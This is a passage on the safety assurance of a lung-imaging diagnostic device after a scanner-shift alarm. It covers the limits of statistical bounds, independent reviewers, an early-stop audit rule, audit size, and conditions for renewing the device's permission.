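| Reviewer | The team that computed the bound. | A radiologist and a statistician who did not work on the bound and can suspend the device. |
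| Expiry | The next alarm. | July 1. Use on updated scanners then ends unless the audit shows a sensitivity of at least 75% and a specificity of at least 90%. |

Treating the 99% confidence level as confidence in the device is unsound, because it covers only chance variation in the samples. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that people overestimate safety when a numerical argument leaves out use outside the validated conditions. Lee and colleagues likewise note that statistical arguments are sensitive to the assumption that conditions stay the same, which a shift alarm puts in doubt.

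A smaller claim is sound, and second reading supports most of it. This claim would hold even at the 50% estimate, so a reviewer could accept it without trusting the bound. But reviewers should reject it, whatever the bound is, if they doubt that radiologists can see the lung edge on the new images.

The rule about the first 50 cases ends use early if the device has clearly failed. A device with 80% sensitivity would miss 20 or more of those cases in about 0.1% of audits, while one with 50% sensitivity would do so in 94%. To keep the risk of wrongly accepting the device at 5%, the full audit needs about 12,000 random images, which means 120 hours of reading at each of the ten hospitals.

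If the hospitals cannot finish by July 1, the manufacturer may ask for an extension but should have to present new evidence. Otherwise it could renew the permission every two weeks using the same bound, and after 26 renewals the device would have been in use for a year without labels.
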